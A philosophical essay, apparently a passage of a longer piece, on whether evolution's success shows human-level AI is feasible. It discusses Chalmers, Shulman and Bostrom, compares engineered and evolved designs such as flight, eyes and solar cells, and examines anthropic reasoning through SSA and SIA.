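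Simon replies that emulating a particular system is different from emulating a type of system. Perhaps nobody can model a particular hurricane well enough to predict the minute and the square mile of its landfall, but people can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. An exact copy of one person's brain would be the first kind of emulation, while human-level AI requires only the second, a new intelligent system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known mathematics can model the brain completely, not that none ever could. He also points out that people get by with incomplete models of the world, so it is unclear why a machine would need perfect ones.

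The history of evolution suggests a further reply. Natural selection produced the brain without any model of it or prediction of how it would behave, so people don't need an accurate theory of the brain to create something as capable, provided they can find a process that produces it. The same point answers the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, another contributor to the symposium, who thought that designing a machine more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology.

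Landgrebe and Smith could still say that only a process as complex as life could produce an intelligent system. Simon doubts that this would rule out computers. Simulations with very simple rules can be complex in most of the ways Landgrebe and Smith list. So can a neural network during training, because its parameters keep changing and small differences can lead to different results.

### Bodies

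In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued against the idea of a mind cut off from the world, on the grounds that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange between the senses, the muscles and the surroundings. According to Awret, he also thought that simulation could not reproduce senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years. Moravec had concluded from the same fact that perception would need a great deal of computing power.

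Chalmers replied that if bodies matter, engineers could put the AI in a robot, or simulate a body and its environment along with the brain. This would take more resources, but the arguments would otherwise stand.

However, a robot may not be enough. *Glamour muscles* (2023), a paper on what embodiment means, makes a distinction that Chalmers's reply does not. It treats having a body and moving it through space as a trivial kind of embodiment, and puts more weight on the work a living thing must keep doing to hold its body together and avoid destruction. A robot with a charged battery and a repair crew hardly has to do this work. The paper also allows that a program with no ability to move could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot. If so, engineers might need to give a machine something it can lose, though not necessarily arms and legs.

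Every intelligent animal that natural selection produced had a body to keep alive, so evolution provides direct evidence only about intelligence of that kind. It doesn't show whether a program without a body would reach the human level, since natural selection never had bodiless creatures to work on. Heylighen's objection therefore limits what one can infer from evolution, but he would need other evidence to show that human-level AI is impossible without a body.

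### Culture

The psychiatrist Chris Nunn feared that AI would leave out culture. Chalmers replied, as he did to Heylighen, that engineers can surround the machine with other intelligent systems or simulate a cultural environment. But culture raises a separate difficulty for the first premise, because evolution did not produce everything we now count as human intelligence.

Natural selection alone produced an animal that could learn a language, copy a technique and teach it to its children. Writing, algebra and experimental science came later, as each generation added to the knowledge it inherited. Natural selection and this accumulation of knowledge overlapped, and Shulman and Bostrom cite genetic research on how selection in humans has recently accelerated. But children whose ancestors never saw a book can learn to read in a few years, so genes can't explain the difference between people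 with writing and people without it.

The economist Robin Hanson thought culture had contributed hugely to human intelligence. Chalmers reports Hanson's observation that the intelligence of human communities had grown over the last 100,000 years by something like the difference between a mouse and a person. Hanson expected such growth, helped by the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, to produce superhuman intelligence even without AI. Chalmers objected that this would be too slow, because at that rate scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years, and he saw no reason to expect culture to raise intelligence much faster.

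If Hanson is even roughly right, the first premise needs qualifying. The average human in Chalmers's definition of AI has been to school, and many of the domains in which human-level AI must match people, such as law and programming, did not exist for most of our species' history. Evolution gave people the ability to acquire these skills, but people developed the skills themselves, partly by trial and error and partly on purpose. The last stage in the development of modern human intelligence was therefore much less blind than the argument implies.

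This weakens the argument less than one might expect. The cultural stage lasted perhaps 100,000 years, about one forty-thousandth of the history of life, and people have already made its discoveries and written many of them down. A machine that can learn from people doesn't have to rediscover algebra. Turing had proposed educating his child machine for much the same reason, and developers now train AI systems on human text.

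A machine might learn less this way than a child does. Children learn from adults who share their senses, needs and emotions, and natural selection may have fitted children's minds to that kind of teacher. If an artificial learner with a different nature did get less out of the same lessons, engineers would have to reproduce some of those needs and emotions or find a way of learning that works without them.

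### The "secondary role"

By the end of the exchange, Chalmers thought less of the evolutionary argument than he had at the start. He still considered it worth taking seriously, but doubts raised by complexity and the selection effect led him to give it "a secondary role" and rely mainly on the argument from emulation, noting that one sound argument is enough to establish a conclusion.

That is true, but either argument may be unsound, so it matters whether they would fail for the same reasons. Both fail if the brain is not mechanical. Luck is a problem only for the evolutionary argument, because neuroscientists could study human brains just as well even if human intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion. Chalmers was right to prefer the emulation argument on this point.

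Complexity is a weaker reason for Chalmers's preference. A brain's fine detail is mainly a problem for people who want to copy it, and under the evolutionary argument engineers could build something quite different. Landgrebe and Smith directed most of their book against emulation. Chalmers was right that the history of evolution is more complex than the brain, but he had also explained why nobody needs to repeat that history. He could fairly say that neuroscientists can examine a brain and estimate how much of it they have yet to understand, whereas nobody can examine the evolutionary past to see how much of it was necessary.

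In his original paper, Chalmers pointed out that making an emulation more accurate does not, beyond a certain point, make it more intelligent. To get from human-level AI to machines that surpass us, he relied on methods that people can keep improving, such as machine learning and artificial evolution. He thought that if human-level AI is possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. Evolution gives a reason to believe this, because it is a search that produced human-level minds without a model to copy, whereas the emulation argument concerns only copying a mind that already exists.

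Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 through machine learning, using a training process that adjusts a network in small steps to improve its performance. Chalmers's evolutionary argument, which he demoted, is therefore a closer guide to how people have built AI than his emulation argument.

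## From evolution to engineers: the 2012 restatement

To accept Chalmers's second premise, a person must believe that evolution had no extraordinary luck, that engineers can match what it did, and that they will do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom gave each of these beliefs its own premise, which makes it easier to see which belief a given objection challenges. They also pointed out that the argument doesn't settle how engineers will produce intelligence. If intelligence evolved, an evolutionary search is one way to produce it, but there may be easier ways, so they wrote out two versions of the argument.

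### The two versions

The problem-difficulty version leaves the method open:

- (1′) Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
- (2′) If so, producing it is non-hard for evolution.
- (3′) If producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find human-level AI extremely difficult to build.
- (4′) If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.
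- (5′) Therefore, engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

An outcome is non-hard if evolution reaches it fairly reliably on a planet like Earth, without extraordinary luck. Since 4′ includes the word "probably", the conclusion should too.

The evolutionary-algorithm version has engineers rerun the search. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes many slightly different copies of a candidate solution, tests them and breeds the next round from the best. This version keeps 1′ and 2′ and continues:

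- (3″) Before long, people will have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as any non-hard process in our evolutionary past involved.
- (4″) Therefore, people will before long be able to produce results comparable to some of evolution's by running evolutionary algorithms, including systems with human-level intelligence.

Both versions depend on 2′, so both are weakened if human intelligence was a fluke. The evolutionary-algorithm version would have a further problem, because engineers might then have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success. The amount of computing required is a problem only for 3″. Shulman and Bostrom thought a straightforward simulation would remain out of reach even after another century of progress in computer chips, and they doubted that the evolutionary-algorithm version could succeed.

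Penrose's objection that no algorithm can reproduce the brain would also defeat 3″, but not necessarily 3′. However, the problem-difficulty version is more exposed to what Chalmers called defeaters, such as a ban or a lack of interest, because it concludes that engineers *will* produce human-level AI, while 4″ is only that people will be *able* to. Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant 4′, which covers the step from being able to build it to building it. The synthesis of maitotoxin stopped unfinished when the money ran out, which is a reason to grant 4′ less readily.

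### The trouble with premise 3′

Because 3″ is so doubtful, the argument has to rely on 3′, and Shulman and Bostrom asked why anyone should believe it. One could be optimistic about human problem-solving in general, or about the ability of AI researchers to find clever new methods. But such optimism needs evidence other than evolution's success, since appealing to that success again to defend 3′ would be circular.

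Too much optimism about engineers, by contrast, makes the appeal to evolution unnecessary, or "otiose" in Shulman and Bostrom's word. If engineers can solve even problems that are extremely difficult for a blind evolutionary process, they will succeed whether or not intelligence was hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom left open how much optimism about AI researchers is justified.

If the argument were supposed to convince everybody, including people with no opinion about engineers' abilities, this dilemma would defeat it. The dilemma is less serious if we treat evolution's success as one piece of evidence among others. Most evidence matters only to people whose other beliefs leave the question open. Here, those are the people who think engineers are better than natural selection but that their advantage has limits.

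### A probabilistic reading

Before considering evolution, a cautious person might think designing a human-level mind could be anything from fairly easy to astronomically hard. If evolution's success was not a fluke, it rules out the hardest end of that range.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a blind search would need 10^10, 10^20, 10^30, 10^40 or 10^50 trials to solve the problem, and that all five are equally likely at the start. Evolution had time for 10^30 trials, and engineers can run 10^20. Engineers would then succeed in two of the five cases, a chance of 40%. Evolution's success rules out the two hardest cases, so engineers would succeed in two of the remaining three, a chance of 67%.

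In the third remaining case, the problem needs 10^30 trials, which evolution could run but engineers cannot. If engineers have enough foresight to choose trials that are each worth 10^10 blind ones, they can solve this case too. The table gives their chance of success for different amounts of foresight.

| Blind trials that one engineer's trial is worth | Chance before considering evolution | Chance afterwards |
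|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 10^10 | 60% | 100% |
| 10^20 | 80% | 100% |
| 10^30 | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, engineers are so good that evolution's success adds nothing, as Shulman and Bostrom warned. It would also add nothing if engineers could only manage a search equivalent to fewer than 10^10 blind trials, because they would fail in every case. Between these extremes, evolution's success can matter a good deal.

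The evidence from evolution matters most to people who started out very pessimistic. Suppose someone adds five still harder possibilities, up to 10^100 trials. If foresight gives the engineers no advantage, their initial chance of success falls to 20%, but it still rises to 67% once evolution's success rules out everything above 10^30. The evidence does not show which of the three remaining cases is true.

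The example makes two simplifications that favour the argument. It assumes that evolution's success rules out the hardest cases, though a lucky search could have succeeded even in those. It also assumes that foresight helps equally on every problem, so that whatever was easier for evolution is also easier for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom concluded only that the evolutionary record should "increase our credence in the feasibility of human-level AI".

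The second simplification is the one that 3′ depends on. Evolution and engineers have worked on many of the same problems, so we can check the simplification by looking at how engineers did on the ones that evolution had already solved.

### Powered flight

Writers on this subject usually start with flight, which has some of the best measurements. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compared two animals with nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). One measure was weight times distance per joule of energy. The wandering albatross scored highest, at 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule. The best machine, the Boeing 747-400, scored 0.39 to 0.83, so the albatross was about two to eight times as efficient.

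The monarch butterfly won on the second measure, distance alone. It can fly at least 100 kilometres per kilojoule. The best machine, a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel, flew 32 metres per kilojoule. *Flights of wonder*, a blog post about the study, gives the overall result as "Evolution mostly won".

The results depend heavily on the measure. A butterfly goes far on a kilojoule mainly because it weighs so little, and several of the machines beat it on the first measure. Neither measure accounts for speed or the amount of cargo, and an airliner would easily win on those. AI Impacts also left out the energy that albatrosses and butterflies take from the wind.

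The study's most useful figure for premise 3′ is the efficiency of the 1903 Wright Flyer, because it shows that engineers achieved flight long before they came close to evolution's efficiency. At 0.022 to 0.061 kilogram-metres per joule, the Flyer was roughly 20 to 140 times less efficient than an albatross. The 747-400, which entered service in 1989, was about 15 times more efficient than the Flyer but still less efficient than the albatross.

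Engineers are still borrowing from birds. An albatross can lock its wing at the shoulder on long flights and unlock it in a gust. According to Airbus' *The albatross is inspiring tomorrow's aircraft wings* (2019), the company's engineers used this idea in a test aircraft with wing-tips that flap freely. Other improvements did not come from birds. AI Impacts later added solar aircraft to its collection, including the Zephyr 8, which more than doubled the unmanned aircraft endurance record of just under 26 days.

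### Does the flight analogy predict anything?

In his 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo tried to derive a date from the comparison. He guessed that powered flight became possible when engines became as powerful for their weight as bird muscle. He had an assistant collect figures on historical engines, and found that the first aeroplanes did appear at about that time. Kokotajlo concluded that the Wright brothers' insights and experiments determined who flew first, but not in which decade. Like Moravec, he thought that stronger engines made cruder designs good enough, so somebody else would soon have succeeded.

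A good engine was not sufficient. Samuel Langley's full-sized aeroplane of 1903 had an engine several times more powerful for its weight than the Wrights', and it crashed into the Potomac twice. Kokotajlo allows for this, saying that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have worked even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. More power makes a working design easier to find, but somebody still has to find it.

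In his view, the corresponding quantities for AI are the size of a neural network and the length of its training. Engines matching bird muscle would correspond to a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. But he gave no argument for choosing these quantities, and the important quantity is much easier to identify in an invention that has already succeeded. He called flight weak evidence and wanted a study of other inventions to see whether flight was typical.

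Kokotajlo's other argument is more useful for 3′, because it doesn't depend on dates. He argued that natural selection produces complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, would make it harder to move around and might not fit through the birth canal. Selection would therefore favour any trick that got the same ability out of a smaller brain, whereas an engineer with access to a power station can build the larger version. If he is right, the brain would be complicated whether or not human-level AI was easy, so its complexity is almost no evidence that the problem is hard.

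Anyone who thinks engineers will fail because brains have some special feature therefore has to show that a machine needs the feature and that engineers won't soon learn to supply it. Kokotajlo described an imaginary sceptic in 1895 who pointed to birds' efficiency and control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need the efficiency, and control was easier than it looked.

He thought someone could make a decent case of this kind about learning from few examples, which people do much better than the AI systems of 2021. The case would have to show that the most valuable jobs need this ability and that larger networks would not provide it. He sketched such a case but was not convinced.

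Kokotajlo's argument is a good answer to people who infer difficulty from complexity. But if the brain would look the same whether or not a simple design exists, studying the brain can't show that one does. Engineers would have to discover that by building machines, so 3′ still needs the outside support that Shulman and Bostrom asked for.

### Eyes, leaves and hands

In *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, Skorka and Joseph (2011) compared 24 electronic image sensors with the eye, about forty years after the invention of the CCD, an early sensor of this kind. They considered power consumption, field of view, sharpness, speed and the range of brightness each sensor could handle, and scored each one by its weakest property. The sensors fell short of the eye by a factor of roughly 40 to 30,000 (1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude). They were weakest in very dim light and in scenes with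 both bright and dark areas.

Scoring by the weakest property is a harsh test of cameras. An eye would do just as badly if scored on its ability to store a picture. The cameras of 2011 were already good enough for astronomy, medicine and television. The gap has probably narrowed since then, as manufacturers have adopted sensors with stacked layers, which Skorka and Joseph recommended because the retina is also layered.

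Engineers are ahead of evolution in using solar energy. A fair comparison is difficult because a solar panel produces electricity, while a plant stores energy in its tissues. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, made the two comparable by supposing that the panel's electricity is used to split water, which stores energy as hydrogen. Panels at the time converted about 18% of sunlight into electricity. After the losses in splitting water, 10 to 11% of the sunlight's energy would end up as fuel over a year. Crops typically store no more than 1%, although they reach about 4% while growing fast.

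Panels have improved considerably since. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026) gives an efficiency of 26.4% for a record silicon module, which would raise the hydrogen figure to about 15% if the other losses stayed the same. The 35.5% in the title is for a cell that combines two materials. According to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026), this exceeds the 33.7% theoretical limit for conventional cells with a single light-absorbing junction.

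Plants do poorly partly because of their history. They capture light with two chemical systems that work in series, and both absorb the same part of the spectrum. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this cuts their efficiency nearly in half, compared with two systems tuned to different parts. They suggest that the first photosynthetic organisms inherited some unsuitable chemistry from ancestors that did not use light. Selection also favored plants that reproduced well, rather than those that stored the most energy. Engineers had neither handicap, and 3′ relies on this kind of advantage.

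Dexterous hands are harder to score, because there is no single quantity to measure. An industrial gripper can lift more than a human hand and repeat a movement more precisely, but a person can find a key in a full pocket or tie a shoelace without looking. Factories have often avoided the difficult part by presenting every object in the same position, much as airports provide runways for aeroplanes. Engineers have an advantage over evolution in being able to change the task, but this helps less with human-level AI, which cannot be limited to convenient tasks.

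### Self-replication and Orgel's rule

Engineers have done much worse at making things that copy themselves. Plants grow more plants, but as Blankenship and colleagues point out, no solar cell can make another. Even the simplest kind of copying has been difficult. The chemist Leslie Orgel suggested in 1968 that life began with RNA, a relative of DNA, which could have copied itself before there were any proteins to help. He tried to reproduce this in the laboratory, and by 1983 RNA strands with a variety of sequences could direct the assembly of their complementary strands. But Dunitz and Joyce (2013) report in their memoir *Leslie E. Orgel* that nobody had yet found a method that worked for every RNA sequence.

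The case counts against the general idea that capable people can soon do whatever a blind process has done, but it is not a clean test of 3′. Natural selection requires something that already reproduces, so the first self-copying molecule must have arisen some other way, perhaps by extraordinary luck. If so, its origin was hard, and 3′ does not apply to it. Orgel also came to suspect that something simpler had preceded RNA.

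"Evolution is cleverer than you are" is Orgel's well-known warning to anyone who compares engineers with evolution. His friend Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, jokingly called it Orgel's Second Rule, according to the Salk Institute's *Salk Chemical Evolution Scientist Leslie Orgel Dies* (2007). People now use it against arguments from ignorance. If a biologist cannot imagine how an organ evolved, or what part of it is for, this may only show the limits of the biologist's imagination. Orgel's First Rule, which Today in Science History's *Leslie Eleazer Orgel Quotes* records, is a similar claim about chemistry, that a protein will evolve to improve a natural process that is too slow or inefficient.

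*The Wonder of Evolution*, from the Sequences, instead emphasizes evolution "being stupid and inefficient and working anyway". The two descriptions are compatible. The search is crude, but it has tested so many organisms over so long a time that the results are often better than anything a person would have thought of, as with the albatross's shoulder. The results can also be poor, as with the chemistry of leaves.

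Orgel's rule is a serious objection to engineers who plan to copy a brain while leaving out the parts that seem unnecessary. It has less force against engineers who build something different and test whether it works, as the Wrights did. But they too should be wary of apparent short cuts, since evolution may have avoided them for reasons the engineers have not noticed.

### The choice of examples

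So far, engineers have beaten plants at collecting solar energy, matched birds in some respects but not others, fallen short of the eye and largely failed at self-replication. We cannot simply count these results, because the examples are not a random sample. AI Impacts admits that it chose its flying machines informally. It began with the 747, the albatross and the butterfly, looked for especially efficient machines when those three scored similarly, and included some other planes "for reasons that are now obscure".

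Flight is a biased example. Moravec and later writers used it because everyone knows that engineers succeeded at it, and a problem on which engineers had made no progress would have provided no machine to measure. Lists of such examples therefore tend to leave out the failures, which makes 3′ look more reliable than it is.

Measuring efficiency has the opposite effect, because evolution is especially good at producing efficient designs. A commenter on the forum post *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* pointed out that organisms have to assemble themselves at ordinary temperatures from whatever materials they can collect. The commenter, who had worked on designs inspired by biology, recommended looking to nature mainly for efficient solutions. Engineers can use furnaces, rare metals and a lot of electricity, so they do better on speed, power or size.

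Some forecasters have used comparisons like these anyway. *Paul Christiano*, a wiki entry about the AI researcher, quotes an account of how Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI. Cotra combined Christiano's table of natural and artificial devices with comparisons between AI systems and animals. For example, a program that played the video game StarCraft had about as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive. The account includes an objection to this comparison: "Impressive at what?" Cotra settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude for AI, which gave a requirement of 10^16 FLOPS.

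That penalty is an estimate of how efficiently a finished AI would run. Premise 3′ is about how hard the design is to find, and energy efficiency is only indirect evidence of that. It would be more helpful to know how long engineers took to match evolution on a large and varied set of problems, including those on which they gave up. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a project that would have answered much of this. The plan was to find, for about thirty problems ranging from jumping and gluing to the work of the liver, how many years engineers needed to reach half of evolution's performance, to match it and to double it. The project has published these questions but no results.

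## Does our own existence show that intelligence was easy to evolve?

Premise 3′ gives grounds for optimism only if evolution produced human intelligence fairly reliably, and premise 2′ is the claim that it did. The obvious evidence for 2′ is that human intelligence evolved on the only planet whose history we know. This may be strong evidence or no evidence at all, depending on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers disagree about. This problem was one of Chalmers's reasons for demoting the argument.

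### Two scenarios

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the earliest nervous systems to brains like ours. Most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution would need extraordinary luck to find one, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

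Suppose every civilisation in the universe checks whether intelligence evolved on its own planet. In both scenarios, all of them find that it did, because planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to check. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to navigate. An engineer might reason that intelligence and sonar both evolved on Earth, so both are roughly what four billion years of evolution should produce. This reasoning is sensible for sonar, because a civilisation can arise on a planet where sonar never evolved. If sonar were very hard to evolve, most civilisations would find none on their own planets.

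Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two hypotheses that start out equally likely: echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. We can't use the same calculation to learn how easily intelligence evolves, because all planets with observers like us have intelligence, however hard it was to evolve. The same is true of whatever our ancestors needed along the way to intelligence. If complex cells or nervous systems took enormous luck, every civilisation that depended on them would still find them in its past.

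### Two rules

The two leading rules for reasoning about this kind of evidence are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Under SIA, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist.

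Shulman and Bostrom compare the rules using a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or contact the other rooms, and everyone knows the setup. You then learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

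Under SSA, the low number is strong evidence that the coin landed heads. If it landed heads, everybody has a number from 1 to 10, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people do. Your number therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, and the probability of heads is 100/101.

Under SIA, your existence is also evidence. Tails would create a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, your existence favours tails by 100 to 1. The low number then favours heads by 100 to 1. The two cancel, so the probability of heads is one half.

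| What you know | Probability of heads under SSA | Probability of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only that you exist | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| That your room is between 1 and 10 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Carlsmith's philosophy thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), states both rules as formulas. Both start with the probability of each possible world given the ordinary evidence. If a world contains n observers with the same evidence as you, and r observers in your reference class, SSA multiplies that world's probability by n/r, while SIA multiplies it by n. Both rules then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

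SSA's answer can depend on the choice of reference class. In another of Carlsmith's examples, God creates one human and nine chimpanzees if the coin lands heads, and ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. SSA gives heads a probability of 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and one half if they don't, and there is no agreed way to decide whether they belong. SIA gives 1/11 either way because its formula doesn't use a reference class.

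Shulman's slides compare SIA to a radio show that calls one random telephone number if a coin lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails is more likely. SIA treats being born much like getting the call, which is odd in a different way, because people in the telephone directory already exist before anyone is called, and people don't exist before they are born. Carlsmith supports SIA, but he finds none of the stories used to justify either rule especially satisfying, and he judges the rules mainly by the answers they give.

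### Applying the rules to evolution

If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, then in both scenarios every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SSA, our existence therefore does not change the relative odds of the two scenarios, so it does not support 2′.

This neutral result requires a very big universe. If only 10^24 planets ever had life, the chance under Hard Intelligence that even one of them produced a civilisation would be about 10^-976, so our existence would almost rule out Hard Intelligence under either rule. Hard Intelligence avoids this objection only if the universe contains something like 10^1000 planets with life. Some cosmological theories describe an infinite universe, so Hard Intelligence remains possible.

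Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence for 2′. Non-hard Intelligence predicts about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so if the two hypotheses start out equally likely, it becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a person who accepts SIA should still be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. No fossil or genetic study is likely to provide evidence strong enough to matter against such odds. Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument" in his slides.

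### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Many people distrust SIA because it settles a question about biology with so little biological evidence. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* retells Bostrom's best-known example of this problem, which comes from physics. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which their evidence supports equally. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely.

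The possibility of an infinite universe makes this problem worse. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under SIA, anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. They allow that people who accept such consequences elsewhere can accept them here too, and that these people will find the evolutionary argument well supported.

Supporters of SIA reply that the alternatives are just as presumptuous. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a 2024 paper in the philosophy journal Synthese, bases this reply on the doomsday argument. Suppose you think it equally likely that there will ever be 100 billion people or 100 quadrillion, and you know that you are among the first 100 billion. If the larger total did not make your existence any more likely, your early position would favour the smaller total by a million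 to one. You could then predict an early end to humanity without knowing anything about wars or diseases. SIA avoids this prediction because it favours the larger total by a million to one before your position is considered, and the two factors cancel.

The paper also uses Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve, who know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They firmly intend to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The paper argues that if SIA is false, Adam can expect the deer, because otherwise he would be one of the first two people out of billions. Bostrom accepts that Adam may reasonably expect the deer but denies that his plan causes it to appear. Carlsmith thinks SIA is the better rule and that people should consider accepting its verdict about the philosopher.

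These examples are a good answer to anyone who rejects SIA as presumptuous but readily accepts SSA. They are weaker support for odds of 10^1000 to one, because both rules could be wrong. SSA can also avoid the doomsday argument if the reference class excludes future people, though the Synthese paper objects that nothing is special about the people alive now.

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Sanford Russell compare these two rules with a third, Compartmentalized Conditionalization, under which you ask only how likely it is, on each hypothesis, that somebody has exactly your evidence. In a big enough universe, somebody almost certainly does in both of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, so our existence again favours neither. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's objection to views of this kind. If the universe is so big that somebody makes every possible observation, whatever the laws of nature are, then on these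 views our observations could not tell us which laws are true.

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that reason never compels anyone to assign particular probabilities to purely self-locating questions, such as which of several observers in a world you are. Carlsmith's versions of SSA and SIA both assume that you should divide your confidence equally among observers with the same evidence as you. If Adlam is right, reason does not require this, so neither rule can oblige anyone to change their mind about 2′.

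### Late arrival, an empty galaxy and simulations

Even under SIA, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves very easily is not necessarily the most likely. SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers see what we see, including that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on their planet. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arrived as late as ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that SIA might therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence appears fairly reliably but typically takes several billion years.

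We also see no sign of aliens. If civilisations were common and able to spread, one might have settled the Earth before people evolved. Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. It might act before civilisations reach our stage, if life or intelligence rarely evolves, or afterwards, if civilisations destroy themselves or cannot travel between the stars. SIA at first seems to favour a late filter, because more civilisations would reach our stage if the filter came after it.

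Mark Xu's analysis, based on interviews with Shulman, shows how strong this effect is. Xu multiplies the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our level by the chance that such a civilisation then spreads between galaxies. The product must be very small, because we see no aliens. Xu uses 10^-10 as an example and supposes that the first probability is equally likely to fall in each of the ten orders of magnitude between 10^-10 and 1.

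Under SIA, you multiply the weight of each value by the number of civilisations it predicts. The chance that more than one star in ten produces a civilisation then rises from 10% to 90%. Xu adds that the highest values would put aliens close enough for us to notice, so the favoured value is somewhat lower. In this model, easy evolution is bad news for us because hardly any civilisation gets much further than ours.

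Xu then argues that the model leaves out simulated observers. A civilisation that spread between galaxies might use a little of its computing power to simulate people in our situation. If these simulations produced a trillion times as many observers like us per galaxy as evolution does on planets whose civilisations never spread, SIA would favour the hypothesis of expansion and simulation by a trillion to one. We would then probably be in a simulation. Xu doesn't endorse this conclusion or SIA. He prefers an approach closer to Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which is about how to act rather than how much to believe.

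How far SIA supports 2′ depends heavily on simulations. Once expanding civilisations are common enough to claim nearly all the available resources, making them more common adds almost no observers. Xu estimates that this takes only about one such civilisation in each region that a civilisation can reach. A cube of space a billion light years on each side contains around 10^20 planets, according to a comment in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion. If one civilisation can fill a region of that size, SIA gives hardly any more support to intelligence arising on most planets than to it arising on one in 10^20.

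SIA would still rule out odds of one in 10^1000. But if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in 10^20, it isn't fairly reliable, so 2′ would be false. Shulman and Bostrom add that if we are probably in a simulation, advanced AI is probably feasible, since it would help to create huge simulated populations. This supports the conclusion of the evolutionary argument without using 2′.

### A reader who cannot choose

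One way to handle uncertainty about which rule is correct is to take a weighted average of their answers. If you think Hard and Non-hard Intelligence are equally likely before considering your own existence, SIA makes Non-hard Intelligence almost certain and SSA leaves it at 50%, so giving the two rules equal weight yields about 75%. If you start with only 10% confidence in Non-hard Intelligence and give SIA only 10% weight, the average is about 19%.

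Philosophers have no agreed method for averaging rules of reasoning, and these figures apply only to a choice between the two extreme scenarios. But our existence alone is not evidence for Hard Intelligence under either rule. An undecided reader can therefore become somewhat more confident that intelligence is not astronomically hard to evolve. How much more confident depends mostly on how much they trust SIA. To go further, they need evidence we were not guaranteed to find, such as similar abilities in other animals or the dates of the main steps in our evolution.

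### Hard to evolve and hard to engineer

If 2′ were false, engineers would lose a reason for confidence, but it would not follow that they must fail. Premise 3′ applies only to what is non-hard for evolution, and engineers have built things that evolution never produced, such as nuclear reactors. Still, if intelligence was hard to evolve, that would be some evidence that it is hard to engineer, because evolution would probably have produced it easily if almost any method could.

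The strength of this evidence depends on which steps in evolution required luck. Shulman's slides give multicellular life as an example of an early step that matters little to AI, since engineers already have computers and don't have to build a body out of cells. The same is true of the origin of life. Even if only one planet in a quadrillion gets past these stages, programmers don't have to repeat them. Luck in the evolution of nervous systems would be a bigger problem for the argument, although people can at least dissect the nervous systems that evolved.

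Evolution may instead have needed luck to produce the part of intelligence that engineers most need. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post, describes a model in which intelligence has two modules, one that is easy to evolve and one that is hard to evolve and contains most of the complexity. At first, a crude substitute does the hard module's job and evolves together with the easy module. Then the hard module appears by sheer luck and replaces the substitute. In that case, even if natural selection improved everything else gradually, evolution would give engineers no evidence that a search can find the hard module in a reasonable time. They would have to discover it themselves or copy it from a brain.

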